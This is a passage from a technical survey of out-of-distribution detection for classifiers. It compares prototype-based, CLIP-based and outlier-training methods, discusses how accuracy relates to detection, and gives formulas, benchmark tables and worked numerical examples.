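Tight clusters can also make unknown inputs harder to detect. In complete neural collapse, all training images of a class have the same embedding, and the embeddings of different classes are equally far apart. A network trained to classify dogs, cats and horses then maps its training set to three points. Wheels don't help distinguish these animals, so training doesn't encourage the network to represent them. The embedding of a bicycle then depends only on features that separate the animals, and if its thin frame activates the same features as a horse's legs, its embedding may be close to those of horses.

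Some of Keshtmand and colleagues' results fit this concern. On the four datasets where the class-level network varied in more directions than the ordinary classifier, it had the higher Mahalanobis AUROC on every pair. On CIFAR-100, where it varied in fewer, it was worse on two of the five unknown datasets. The instance-level network, which keeps the most variation, was best at separating CIFAR-10 from handwritten digits. This is only a correlation across five datasets, and the networks differed in other ways besides their spectra.

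Other results suggest that collapse can help. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that scores that compare an embedding with class means worked better in networks with stronger collapse. This is plausible because a class mean describes a tight cluster better than a loose one. CIDER's low average FPR95 is weaker evidence, because the embeddings of its known test images are about 21 degrees from their prototypes, far from complete collapse.

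None of these experiments measures lost features directly. A researcher could test for this by freezing a network and training a simple classifier on its embeddings to separate labelled known and unknown images. If this classifier succeeds where the detection score fails, the embeddings still contain the information and a better score could use it. If the classifier fails too, training has probably discarded the information or made it hard to recover.

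### More than one prototype per class

A single prototype suits a class whose images all look alike, but many classes are more varied. PALM (2024), a successor to CIDER, lets each class have several prototypes, so its images can form several groups.

Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, examined a PALM network with six prototypes for each of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes. They found 55 pairs of prototypes from different classes that practically coincided, including some of leopards and tigers and some of roses and tulips. Their method, APEX, chooses the number separately for each class before training. It computes embeddings of the class's images with DINOv2, a large pretrained encoder, divides them into $k$ groups for several values of $k$, and keeps the $k$ that minimises

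$$N_k \ln n_c - 2 \ln \hat{L}_k$$

where $n_c$ is the number of images in the class, $N_k$ is the number of parameters needed to describe the groups, and $\hat{L}_k$ is the likelihood of the embeddings given those groups. More groups fit the images better, and the first term charges for the extra parameters.

APEX also adjusts the Mahalanobis score by dividing the squared distance to each class by $1 + \alpha\,\text{Conf}(c)$, with $\alpha = 0.5$. $\text{Conf}(c)$ is higher if the prototypes of class $c$ are close to their own images and far from other classes. A squared distance of 20 becomes 12.5 when $\text{Conf}(c)$ is 1.2 and 14.3 when it is 0.8. $\text{Conf}(c)$ sums a term for each prototype, so the detector tends to accept inputs at larger distances from varied classes.

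The table shows average FPR95:

| Method | CIFAR-100, far-OOD | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNN+ | 60.2% | 78.3% | 37.9% |
| CIDER | 47.0% | 77.9% | 37.5% |
| PALM | 33.4% | 66.5% | 33.9% |
| APEX | 29.3% | 63.3% | 32.4% |

Most of the improvement over CIDER came with PALM. Choosing the right number for each class seems to matter less than Peng and colleagues claim. Before they adjusted the score, FPR95 on the far-OOD sets was 30.1%. When they shuffled the numbers among the classes, it was 30.8%, and the standard deviation between runs was 1.3 points.

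On Places365, APEX had an AUROC of 84.9, well above CIDER's, so prototypes don't always do badly on scenes. The result supports the view that forcing a varied class into one cluster can harm detection, although PALM and APEX also change other parts of the training. CIDER's large lead over KNN+ on the CIFAR-100 far-OOD sets almost disappears in the other two columns. Even APEX accepts nearly two thirds of near-OOD images.

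### Prototypes for time series

A test on time series raises doubts about whether the dispersion loss is necessary. *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) presents HyperTF, a method for signals such as heart recordings and motion-sensor data. One encoder processes the signal over time and another its frequencies. Both share one set of prototypes and train with the same kind of loss as CIDER's compactness loss, but the optimiser adjusts the prototypes. A further loss term trains the two embeddings of each signal to point in the same direction.

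Lunardi and colleagues used 158 datasets, treating each in turn as known and the others as unknown. They counted datasets from the same type of sensor as near-OOD. The table also includes the F1-score on known classes, which combines precision and recall:

| Method | Near-OOD FPR95, one channel | Near-OOD FPR95, several channels | F1, one channel | F1, several channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, Mahalanobis | 15.8% | 18.2% | 79.0 | 70.6 |
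| SSD+ | 12.9% | 10.0% | 67.5 | 70.2 |
| CIDER | 15.4% | 13.8% | 78.9 | 77.8 |
| HyperTF | 12.9% | 6.1% | 82.5 | 81.7 |

With one channel, HyperTF detects unknown signals no better than SSD+ but classifies known ones much better. The batch size of eight may have hurt SSD+, because it leaves each signal few others of the same class to be compared with. CIDER and HyperTF compare each signal with prototypes instead, so they depend less on what else is in the batch.

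Lunardi and colleagues then tested the components on the datasets with several channels, using the KNN score. Switching an ordinary classifier to cosines between unit-length vectors cut the near-OOD FPR95 from 20.7% to 11.6%, and adding a layer that processes the input lowered it to 10.2%. The rate was 10.8% with an additional compactness term and 12.5% with CIDER's loss for separating prototypes. On far-OOD signals, these last three versions had rates of 7.2%, 6.7% and 7.2%. At least for these signals, most of the benefit therefore came from switching to cosines, and the loss for separating prototypes added nothing. The classification loss already separates the prototypes to some extent, because it penalises a signal for being close to the wrong one.

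### Detection with image-text models

Class labels require somebody to assign each image a class from a fixed list, whereas many images on the web already have captions. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and another for text. Its contrastive training pulls each image towards its own caption and pushes it away from the other captions in the batch.

With CLIP, the user writes the class list at test time. The text encoder turns phrases such as "a photo of a dog" into embeddings $t_1, \dots, t_K$, and the image gets the label whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's embedding. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes zero-shot detectors, which use no images of the known classes, from few-shot detectors, which use a few.

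Maximum concept matching (MCM), a zero-shot score by Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), works like MSP, with cosines in place of the logits:

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_i \frac{\exp\bigl(\text{sim}(x, t_i)/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\bigl(\text{sim}(x, t_j)/\tau\bigr)}$$

CLIP uses a temperature of about 0.01, but MCM uses 1. The earlier example on which MSP failed, a dog that fits five of a thousand classes equally well, shows why. Suppose the dog's cosine is 0.30 with each of the five breeds and 0.20 with every other class, while an unknown object has a cosine of 0.24 with one class and 0.18 with the rest. At a temperature of 0.01, the dog scores 0.20 and the unknown object 0.29, which is again the wrong order. At a temperature of 1, the scores are 0.00110 and 0.00106, close together but in the right order. At this temperature, the other four breeds barely lower the dog's score, which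 mostly reflects how far the best match exceeds the average.

MCM compares an image only with the known classes. Negative labels add rival words that don't belong to any of them. Jiang and colleagues (2024) selected thousands of such words from a dictionary by looking for those least similar to the known class names. Their score is the share of the softmax total that goes to the known names:

$$S_{\text{neg}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{known}} \exp\bigl(\text{sim}(x, t_i)/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_{i \in \text{known}} \exp\bigl(\text{sim}(x, t_i)/\tau\bigr) + \sum_{j \in \text{rival}} \exp\bigl(\text{sim}(x, t_j)/\tau\bigr)}$$

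For example, an image of a bicycle might have cosines of 0.24 with "dog", 0.18 with "cat" and 0.17 with "horse". At a temperature of 0.01, softmax over these three names gives "dog" a probability of 99.7%. Adding the rival word "bicycle", with a cosine of 0.31, reduces the three names' combined probability to 0.1%. Rival words thus provide the "none of these" class that an ordinary classifier lacks, without requiring example images.

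This depends on which words are on the rival list. A word like "lawn" can receive part of the score for a photo of a dog sitting on grass. The list may have no good match for an unknown species that closely resembles a known class, because the selection favours words unlike the known names. This may be why detectors with negative labels do very well on plants from iNaturalist but much less well on NINCO.

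### What "unknown" means when the model may have seen the class

CLIP's training data almost certainly included captions that mention bicycles, so a bicycle isn't new to it as it would be to a classifier trained only on dogs, cats and horses. Miyai and colleagues therefore define an unknown input for CLIP as one that belongs to none of the classes the user names, whatever the pretraining data contained. If the user lists only those three animals, a bicycle is unknown, but it becomes known when the user adds "bicycle" to the list, without any change to the model's weights.

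This definition suits a system that has to stay within a task, such as a food classifier that receives selfies. It's less suitable for a driving system that might encounter an object nobody anticipated. If few captions describe such an object and no name outside the known list fits it, the closest match may be a name on the list.

The usual tests mostly cover the easier situation, where the model has already learned about the classes it should reject. Miyai and colleagues describe a shift from comparing ImageNet with unrelated datasets to splitting ImageNet's own classes into known and unknown, which requires finer distinctions. But the withheld classes are still ordinary objects with common names, and CLIP has probably learned many of them from captions.

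The class list can also cause errors. If a user writes "crane" and means the bird, the text embedding may partly represent the machine, and the detector could accept photographs of building sites. If the user forgets a class the system should handle, the detector will treat images of that class as unknown and may refuse them. The user can correct either mistake by editing the list, without retraining the model.

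## How training for accuracy and training for rejection affect each other

Every detector described so far depends on a network that developers usually train to be as accurate as possible on known inputs. If more accurate networks were also better at detection, a developer could improve both accuracy and detection by training a better classifier and adding a post-hoc score. Training a network to reject unknown inputs can also change how well it labels known ones.

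### Evidence that accuracy helps

The best-known evidence comes from *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021), which found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on known classes and AUROC for detecting unknown ones. Vaze, Han and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on some of the classes in a dataset and used the rest as unknown inputs. Handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10 each had six known classes and four unknown, while Tiny ImageNet had 20 known and 180 unknown. The experiments used five splits per dataset and three training methods: ordinary classification and two versions of ARPL, which learns points that stand for "everything but this class" and scores an input by its distance from them.

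Some of that correlation comes from differences in difficulty between datasets. Digits are easy to classify, and an unfamiliar digit is easy to spot, while Tiny ImageNet is hard in both respects. Combining results from the two produces a correlation even if a better classifier is no better at spotting unfamiliar inputs within either dataset.

Vaze and colleagues' experiment with ImageNet-1K avoids this problem because the known classes stay the same. They tested published networks of many designs on two sets of 1,000 other ImageNet categories, an easy set and a hard one whose categories resemble the known classes. The correlation was 0.63 on the easy set and 0.88 on the hard one. Among ResNets alone, it was 1.00 and 0.99.

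Their theoretical explanation uses calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of its predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are right. With unlimited data, the usual classification loss is lowest when the classifier is calibrated, so a network with fewer test errors may also be closer to calibrated, which would make low confidence a more reliable warning. But calibration only concerns known inputs. In the earlier example, a perfect three-class classifier still gave a confidence of 0.90 to a photograph that was probably a bicycle.

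Vaze and colleagues also improved the ordinary classifier with longer training, stronger augmentation (random changes to the training images) and label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class slightly below 1. With its maximum logit as the detection score, this classifier beat the previous best results on four of six standard benchmarks. When ARPL was given the same improvements, the two performed almost equally well. Some of the apparent progress in detection had therefore come from comparing new methods with poorly trained classifiers.

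### 56 networks with the same architecture

ResNets differ mainly in size, so a correlation within that family doesn't show what happens when a developer keeps the same network and changes the training. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested the effect of changing the training on 56 ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet. The training methods included many kinds of augmentation, contrastive learning, modern recipes that combine several techniques, and adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. None of these methods was designed for OOD detection.

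They ran 21 post-hoc detectors on every network, retuning the detectors' settings each time. The eight test sets were the five near- and far-OOD sets of OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K benchmark, handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, and a synthetic set that imitates problems such as sensor failures.

Up to the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 (76.19%), more accurate networks were better at detection, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level the correlation was −0.08, and across all the networks it was 0.04. The average decline is very weak, because accuracy accounts for less than 1% of the variation in detection ranks. It is statistically significant, but the calculation counts each network many times, once for every detector and kind of unknown input.

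The rise mainly reflects the effect of adversarial training, which most of the networks below 76% accuracy had gone through. The strongest version lowered accuracy to 54.6% and the average AUROC to about 71. The same procedure with the input alterations set to zero, which amounts to ordinary training, gave an accuracy of 75.9% and an average AUROC of 88.9. A network that is less accurate for some other reason may behave differently.

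The averages hide large differences between training methods. These are some of the individual networks, with AUROC averaged over all detectors and test sets:

| Training | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 88.9 |
| AugMix (combines altered copies of one image) | 77.6% | 89.7 |
| AutoAugment (learned choice of alterations) | 77.5% | 89.5 |
| Mixup | 77.6% | 84.1 |
| Supervised contrastive | 77.4% | 79.0 |
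| CutMix | 78.6% | 79.7 |
| timm A2 (combined recipe) | 79.9% | 86.7 |
| TorchVision 2 (combined recipe) | 80.9% | 74.3 |

Four of these networks have accuracies between 77.4% and 77.6%, but their average AUROC ranges from 79.0 to 89.7. Supervised contrastive training does badly here, although it worked well with the KNN and Mahalanobis scores in the previous section. Two thirds of the 21 detectors use the network's output, and contrastive training does not shape that output directly.

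Krumpl and colleagues then divided the variance in AUROC among its causes. The kind of unknown input explained 34%, the network 10% and the detector 7%. Another 21% came from the interaction between network and detector, since some detectors work better with some networks than with others. When they left out the near-OOD sets, on which most detectors do poorly, the interaction's share rose to about a third. A developer therefore can't pick the best detector from a ranking made on a different network.

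Above 76% accuracy, SCALE and ReAct got much worse, Gram barely changed, and one softmax-based score didn't decline at all. SCALE still had the best average rank because it did very well on many networks, and Gram came second. Gram had done worse than MSP on ImageNet in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. The choice of test sets may explain why Gram's results differ. Three of the eight sets used by Krumpl and colleagues contain digits, clothing or synthetic images, and they found Gram especially steady on such inputs.

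Both studies can be right. A larger network trained in the same way tends to improve at both classification and detection, while a new training recipe for the same network may improve only accuracy. Vaze and colleagues added an augmentation similar to AutoAugment, which also did well in Krumpl and colleagues' tests. Most of the evidence for a decline in detection comes from ResNet-50. Krumpl and colleagues also tried four vision transformers, which were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detection.

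### Why mixup and CutMix harm some scores

Mixup trains a network on blends of two images, $x_a$ and $x_b$, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_a + (1 - \lambda) x_b, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_a + (1 - \lambda) y_b$$

CutMix pastes a piece of one image onto another and divides the label between their classes in proportion to the area each image covers. This teaches the network to respond moderately to images that mix features of several classes.

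The labels affect the size of the logits. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the correct logit rises further above the others. With a blend of 70% dog and 30% cat, the loss is lowest when the dog logit exceeds the cat logit by $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, and a larger gap increases the loss. Label smoothing has a similar effect on unblended images. If it spreads a tenth of the probability over 1,000 classes, the loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by about 9.1, even for the clearest photograph. Training then does little to give typical known images the very high logits that separate them from unknown ones.

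The measurements of Krumpl and colleagues fit this explanation. From ordinary training through mixup and CutMix to TorchVision 2, which uses both along with label smoothing, the embeddings became shorter and varied less. The highest logits fell into a narrower range, and known and unknown images overlapped more. The table shows FPR95 with iNaturalist as the unknown data:

| Training | Maximum logit | ReAct |
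|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Mixup | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.5% | 88.6% |

Krumpl and colleagues ran these tests with the OpenOOD library, which has used both conventions for FPR95, so these figures are best compared with one another rather than with results from other studies.

ReAct's performance drops the most because it relies on unknown images producing less activity on average than known ones, but with occasional spikes. This pattern fades as the training changes, so capping the spikes no longer helps distinguish unknown images from known ones. KNN and Gram compare an input with training data that has passed through the same network, so they adapt to whatever embeddings the training produces.

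In *OOD Augmentation May Be at Odds with Open-Set Recognition*, Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2022) blame the altered images. If an alteration produces images unlike any real member of a class, training the network to label them as that class widens the range of inputs it treats as known, and unknown classes may fall inside that range. They recommend replacing rotation, mirroring and mixup with AutoAugment or the similar RandAugment.

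They measured how unusual the altered images are by checking how well a network trained without augmentation could tell them from the originals. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.90 for rotation, 0.78 for RandAugment, 0.76 for mixup, 0.73 for AutoAugment and 0.69 for mirroring. These results support avoiding rotation, but not preferring RandAugment to mixup or AutoAugment to mirroring. But by their other measure, the increase in the network's loss on altered images, mixup is far more unusual than RandAugment. Avoiding rotation also fits the CSI experiments, in which treating rotated copies as matches for the original made detection worse.

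### Detecting errors and detecting unknown inputs

A detector might benefit from accuracy simply because it confuses misclassified known inputs with unknown ones, and an accurate classifier misclassifies fewer. Krumpl and colleagues tested this by splitting the known images into those the network got right and those it got wrong. The table shows the AUROC for three scores:

| Score | Right against wrong predictions | Correctly classified against unknown | Misclassified against unknown |
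|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.8 | 90.7 | 67.7 |
| KNN | 63.2 | 89.1 | 84.0 |
| Gram | 50.0 | 89.7 | 89.7 |

MSP is good at detecting the classifier's mistakes, but this makes it worse at separating those mistakes from unknown inputs. Gram distinguishes right predictions from wrong ones no better than chance, and it separates both from unknown inputs equally well.

These figures give an estimate of how much detection should gain from accuracy. If the classifier labels a share $a$ of known inputs correctly, the overall AUROC is the weighted average

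$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1 - a) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

If the two parts stay the same, raising accuracy from 76% to 81% adds $0.05 \times (90.7 - 67.7) \approx 1.2$ points for MSP, 0.3 points for KNN and nothing for Gram. The training recipe can have a much larger effect. Mixup, for example, raised accuracy but lowered the average AUROC by about five points.

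Most of the 21 detectors do more than find classification errors. Their average AUROC for separating known inputs from unknown ones was about 10 points lower when the known inputs were misclassified than when they were classified correctly, and networks with a high AUROC in one case usually had a high AUROC in the other. With the original ResNet-50, every detector separated even the misclassified inputs from unknown ones better than chance.

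The better behaviour depends on what the system has to refuse. A system that uses only Gram will accept wrong answers on known inputs as readily as right ones, so it needs a separate confidence score to apply the joint rule.

### Noisy labels

Training data often contain wrong labels, and researchers have developed methods for training accurate classifiers despite them. In *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked whether these classifiers can also detect unknown inputs. They trained networks with seven such methods, froze the networks, and used the energy score to detect unknown inputs.

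On CIFAR-100 with random noise in 50% of the training labels, six of the methods reached an accuracy between 74.6% and 79.3%. On near-OOD images, five of them had an AUROC between 75 and 77.4, while RRL had 47.8. On far-OOD images, AUROC ranged from 56.6 to 76.1, and the methods differed even without RRL. DivideMix had a far-OOD AUROC of 60.4 and an accuracy of 75.6%, while UNICON had 76.1 and 77.6%. The most accurate method, ProMix, had a far-OOD AUROC of 63.9.

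Mao and colleagues trace the problem to known images that the network misclassifies with low confidence. For DivideMix, the AUROC for separating misclassified known images from unknown ones fell from about 71 with clean labels to about 50 with noisy ones, which is no better than chance. The number of misclassified images also fell, but the remaining errors had moved closer to the unknown images.

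The embeddings changed in a similar way. Mao and colleagues estimated how many directions each group of images uses with the participation ratio:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i v_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}$$

where $v_i$ is the variance in direction $i$. Four directions with equal variance give 4. If one direction has 97% of the variance and the others 1% each, the ratio is 1.06. On CIFAR-100 with 50% noise, it was 50 to 69 for correctly classified images, 23 to 30 for misclassified ones and 35 to 42 for unknown ones. By this measure, misclassified images resemble unknown images more than they resemble correctly classified ones. Mao and colleagues suggest that conflicting labels lead the network to discount the features that would identify a class, which leaves these images near the boundaries between classes.

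The evidence is limited because most results come from a single run. Accuracy and AUROC also still had a correlation of about 0.71 across the benchmark. Results with real labelling errors were mixed. On a set of food photographs with labels from the web, RRL had both the highest accuracy and the best detection. A developer with noisy labels should measure detection separately, since two methods with similar accuracy can differ by 15 points or more in detection.

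### Training with sample outliers

Developers can also train a network for rejection directly by showing it examples of things it should not recognise. Outlier exposure, by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), adds a set of collected outliers to the training data and penalises confident predictions on them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\bigl[-\log p_y(x)\bigr] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Bigl[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \log p_j(x)\Bigr]$$

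The second term treats every outlier as if its label were spread evenly over all $K$ classes. With three classes, an outlier with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has a penalty of 3.08. The penalty is lowest, at 1.10, when each probability is a third.

In theory, this need not cost any accuracy. Suppose that inputs like $x$ occur among both the known data and the outliers, and let $r(x)$ be the ratio of the outlier density to the known density. The output that minimises the loss is

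$$p_y(x) = \frac{P_{\text{in}}(y \mid x) + \lambda r(x)/K}{1 + \lambda r(x)}$$

The outliers add the same amount to every class, so they change the confidence but not which class is most probable. With ten classes, $\lambda = 0.5$ and a true class probability of 0.95, the confidence is 0.91 if $r(x) = 0.1$ and 0.67 if $r(x) = 1$. Any loss of accuracy must therefore come from the limits of a real network, which is trained on finite data and uses the same weights for both objectives.

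The energy-margin loss of Liu and colleagues acts on the energy score instead of the probabilities. With higher scores for known inputs, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\bigl[\max(0,\, m_{\text{in}} - S(x))^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\bigl[\max(0,\, S(x) - m_{\text{out}})^2\bigr]$$

and the developer adds a multiple of it to the classification loss. If $m_{\text{in}}$ is 10 and $m_{\text{out}}$ is 5, a known input with a score of 8 has a penalty of 4, an outlier with a score of 9 has a penalty of 16, and an outlier with a score of 3 has none. Softmax ignores a constant added to all the logits, so a flexible enough network could satisfy both margins without changing any class probability.

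### Synthetic outliers

Collected outliers may not resemble the unknown inputs that appear later, so some methods create their own. VOS, by Du and colleagues (2022), fits a normal distribution to the embeddings of each known class, draws points from it and keeps the least probable ones as virtual outliers $v$. It then trains the network to separate them from known inputs by their energy scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VOS}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\bigl[\log(1 + e^{-\phi(S(x))})\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{v}\bigl[\log(1 + e^{\phi(S(v))})\bigr]$$

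Here $\phi$ is a small learned function that turns the score into evidence that the input is known. The loss is small when $\phi$ is high for known inputs and low for virtual outliers.

Virtual outliers of this kind stay close to their class. In a spherical normal distribution with 512 dimensions, the least probable of 10,000 random points is only about 12% farther from the centre than a typical one. These outliers mark the edge of each class but leave most of the space between classes empty.

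Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can explore more of that space. It treats a point $v$ as a moving object with a random momentum $m$ and a total energy of

$$H(v, m) = U(v) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert m \rVert^2$$

where $U$ is low in the regions the developer wants to sample. This energy is a different quantity from the detection score. The method follows the object for several steps and accepts the new position with probability $\min(1, e^{-(H_{\text{new}} - H_{\text{old}})})$. If $H$ has risen by 0.1, for example, the probability is 0.90. The point can therefore travel far without many rejected moves. HamOS, a detector from 2025, uses this to place synthetic outliers where known embeddings are sparse.

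Neither method needs outlier images. But a synthetic embedding doesn't come from a real image, so it can't restore features, such as wheels, that training on animals has discarded.

Mao and colleagues added virtual outliers in the style of VOS to PSSCL, one of their methods for noisy labels. These are the results on CIFAR-10, without and with the addition:

| Label noise | Accuracy | Far-OOD AUROC |
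|---|---|---|
| 20% random | 96.4% → 97.2% | 93.4 → 95.8 |
| 50% random | 95.6% → 96.3% | 92.3 → 95.9 |
| 80% random | 93.7% → 95.9% | 87.8 → 91.0 |
| 40% asymmetric | 93.9% → 94.4% | 87.5 → 93.7 |

Accuracy and detection both improved in every case, though accuracy gains of less than a percentage point could be chance. Near-OOD detection improved less consistently. *HamBR* (2026) presents a differently named method for noisy labels, based on Hamiltonian dynamics. It reports the same average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 as Mao and colleagues, 18.3% at 20% noise and 19.6% at 50%, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence.

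### What outlier training does to accuracy

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*, compared several methods that train on collected outliers. They used the ordinary CIFAR-10 and "long-tailed" versions of three datasets, marked LT below. In the two CIFAR versions, the most common class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest. The test sets contain equal numbers of each class. The table gives accuracy on all known images, before any refusals, and then the average AUROC:

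| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT | ImageNet-LT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, MSP | 93.5% / 85.9 | 72.3% / 72.3 | 41.0% / 61.0 | 39.7% / 53.8 |
| Outlier exposure | 92.8% / 96.7 | 73.3% / 89.9 | 39.0% / 72.9 | 37.6% / 66.3 |
| Energy with outliers | 93.1% / 96.6 | 74.7% / 89.3 | 39.1% / 71.1 | 38.5% / 64.8 |
| OECC | 92.0% / 96.3 | 60.2% / 87.3 | 32.9% / 70.4 | 38.3% / 63.1 |
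| NTOM | 91.4% / 96.9 | 66.4% / 92.9 | | |
| SOFL | 89.1% / 96.7 | 54.4% / 91.1 | | |

On the balanced CIFAR-10, outlier exposure lowered accuracy by 0.6 points and the energy method by 0.4, while raising AUROC by almost 11 points. SOFL reduced accuracy by more than 4 points and reached practically the same AUROC, so a developer can often avoid a large loss of accuracy by choosing another method.

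The differences are much larger when classes are unequal in size. On CIFAR-10-LT, OECC, which changes the penalty on outliers and adds a calibration term, lost 12 points of accuracy, and SOFL lost 18. NTOM, which puts all outliers into one extra class and trains on the most informative ones, had the best AUROC but lost 6 points of accuracy. Outlier exposure and the energy method were slightly more accurate than ordinary training on CIFAR-10-LT and slightly less accurate on the other two long-tailed datasets.

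Part of the loss of accuracy may come from batch normalisation, a step in many networks that subtracts each channel's average over a batch of images and divides by its standard deviation. If a channel averages 2 for known images and 0 for outliers, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, a batch with equal numbers of each has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41. An average known image then gets a normalised value of 0.71, instead of the 0 it would get in a batch of only known images. The later layers must therefore classify known images using values that partly reflect the outliers. Wang and colleagues argue that statistics from mixed batches help detection but don't suit classification.

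### Why rare classes suffer most

The formula for the best output under outlier exposure suggests why unequal class sizes cause problems. The ratio $r(x)$ compares outliers with known training images, so it is higher for classes with few training images. In CIFAR-10-LT, airplanes are the most common class and trucks the rarest. If an airplane photograph has a ratio of 0.1, a truck photograph that is equally typical of its class and equally likely to appear among the outliers has a ratio of 10. With the same settings as before, the confidence is 0.91 for the airplane and 0.24 for the truck, even if the network can recognise both equally well.

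A confidence threshold would then refuse the truck. That might be right on average if trucks were as rare in use as in training, but the system would hardly ever give an answer for a truck. If trucks are common in use, the ratio learned in training is wrong.

Wang and colleagues plotted the embeddings of a network trained with outlier exposure. On the balanced dataset, the outliers were well separated from every class. On CIFAR-10-LT, they stayed apart from common classes such as airplanes and birds but overlapped heavily with rare ones such as horses and ships. The network tends to make low-confidence predictions on rare classes because they have few examples, and outlier exposure trains it to do the same on outliers.

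Because of the overlap, a threshold that catches 95% of unknown images also makes the network refuse 15% of known images when it is trained on the balanced dataset and 35% when it is trained on the long-tailed one. On the long-tailed dataset, these refusals cut the share of known images it answers correctly from 74% to about 57%.

Standard corrections for class imbalance didn't solve the problem. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10-LT from 73.3% to 70.4% and AUROC by about half a point. Two other corrections changed accuracy by less than a point and didn't improve AUROC.

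PASCL, a method proposed by Wang and colleagues, adds a contrastive loss only for images from rare classes. The loss pulls images of the same rare class together and pushes them away from outliers and other rare classes. It doesn't pull outliers towards one another, since they may have nothing in common. PASCL also gives the network a second set of normalisation and output layers, which it trains on known images alone and uses for classification.

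On ImageNet-LT, PASCL reached 45.5% accuracy, compared with 37.6% for outlier exposure, and raised AUROC from 66.3 to 68.0. The extra layers may account for much of the gain in accuracy. On CIFAR-100-LT, the contrastive loss raised accuracy from 39.0% to 40.3%, and the extra layers raised it to 43.1%. But PASCL trains those layers with a loss that also corrects for unequal class sizes, so the improvement doesn't show how much the outliers had reduced accuracy. Overall accuracy doesn't show which classes a threshold excludes, so a developer who uses outlier training should check the refusal rate for each known class.

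### Test classes among the training outliers

Outlier training produces large gains in AUROC, but these gains can be misleading if the training outliers include the classes later used as unknown inputs in testing, as in the first version of OpenOOD. If the outliers include bicycles, rejecting bicycles in the test doesn't show that the network would reject an unfamiliar object such as a wheelbarrow.

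The overlap can be hard to avoid. Wang and colleagues followed earlier work in taking outliers for their CIFAR networks from 80 Million Tiny Images, which is also the source of CIFAR-100, one of their sets of unknown images. Even if a developer deletes every CIFAR image from the outliers, a collection of that size probably still contains other pictures of the same kinds of objects, such as apples and bottles. This exposure doesn't guarantee good detection, though. With outlier exposure on CIFAR-10-LT, CIFAR-100 had the lowest AUROC of the six test sets, at 83.4.

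Test classes can also influence a network in less obvious ways. Azizmalayeri and Rohban point out that the final version of OpenGAN, a detector trained on generated outliers, was selected using a validation set containing the same unknown classes as the test set. Similarly, the vision transformer tested by Vaze and colleagues detected unknown inputs better than its accuracy predicted, but it had been pretrained on categories from the "unknown" sets.

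Azizmalayeri and Rohban compared pretraining a small transformer on ImageNet photographs with pretraining it on computer-generated fractals. The AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.90 with the photographs and 0.82 with the fractals. On digits and house numbers, which ImageNet hardly covers, the AUROCs were about equal. The gain on CIFAR-10 could come from pretraining on images of the unknown classes or from better features for the known ones, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

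Outlier sets can also contain known classes. If unlabelled photographs of dogs are among the outliers for a dog classifier, the penalty trains the network to be less confident about dogs. In the formula, these images raise $r(x)$ for dogs, just as a shortage of training images does for a rare class.

Wang and colleagues ran a cleaner test on ImageNet-LT. They took the training outliers from 500 classes and the unknown test images from 1,000 others, and neither group overlapped with the known classes. Outlier exposure still raised AUROC from 53.8 to 66.3, so its benefit doesn't depend entirely on having seen the test classes. But at a threshold that rejected 95% of the unknown images, the network also rejected 88% of the known ones.

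## Inputs on which detectors fail

A detector can fail because its score is poor or because some unknown inputs look the same as known ones. In the second case, no training method or score can reduce the error rates below a minimum set by how closely the unknown inputs resemble the known ones.

### The overlap bound

As before, $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ are the densities of known and unknown inputs. Their overlap is

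$$\Omega = \int \min\bigl(p_{\text{in}}(x),\, p_{\text{out}}(x)\bigr)\, dx$$

which is 0 if no input could belong to both groups and 1 if the two distributions are identical. Any detector divides the possible inputs into a set $A$ that it accepts and a set $R$ that it refuses. Replacing each density with the smaller of the two can only lower the total, so

$$\underbrace{\int_R p_{\text{in}}\,dx}_{\text{false alarms}} + \underbrace{\int_A p_{\text{out}}\,dx}_{\text{misses}} \;\ge\; \int_R \min(p_{\text{in}}, p_{\text{out}})\,dx + \int_A \min(p_{\text{in}}, p_{\text{out}})\,dx = \Omega$$

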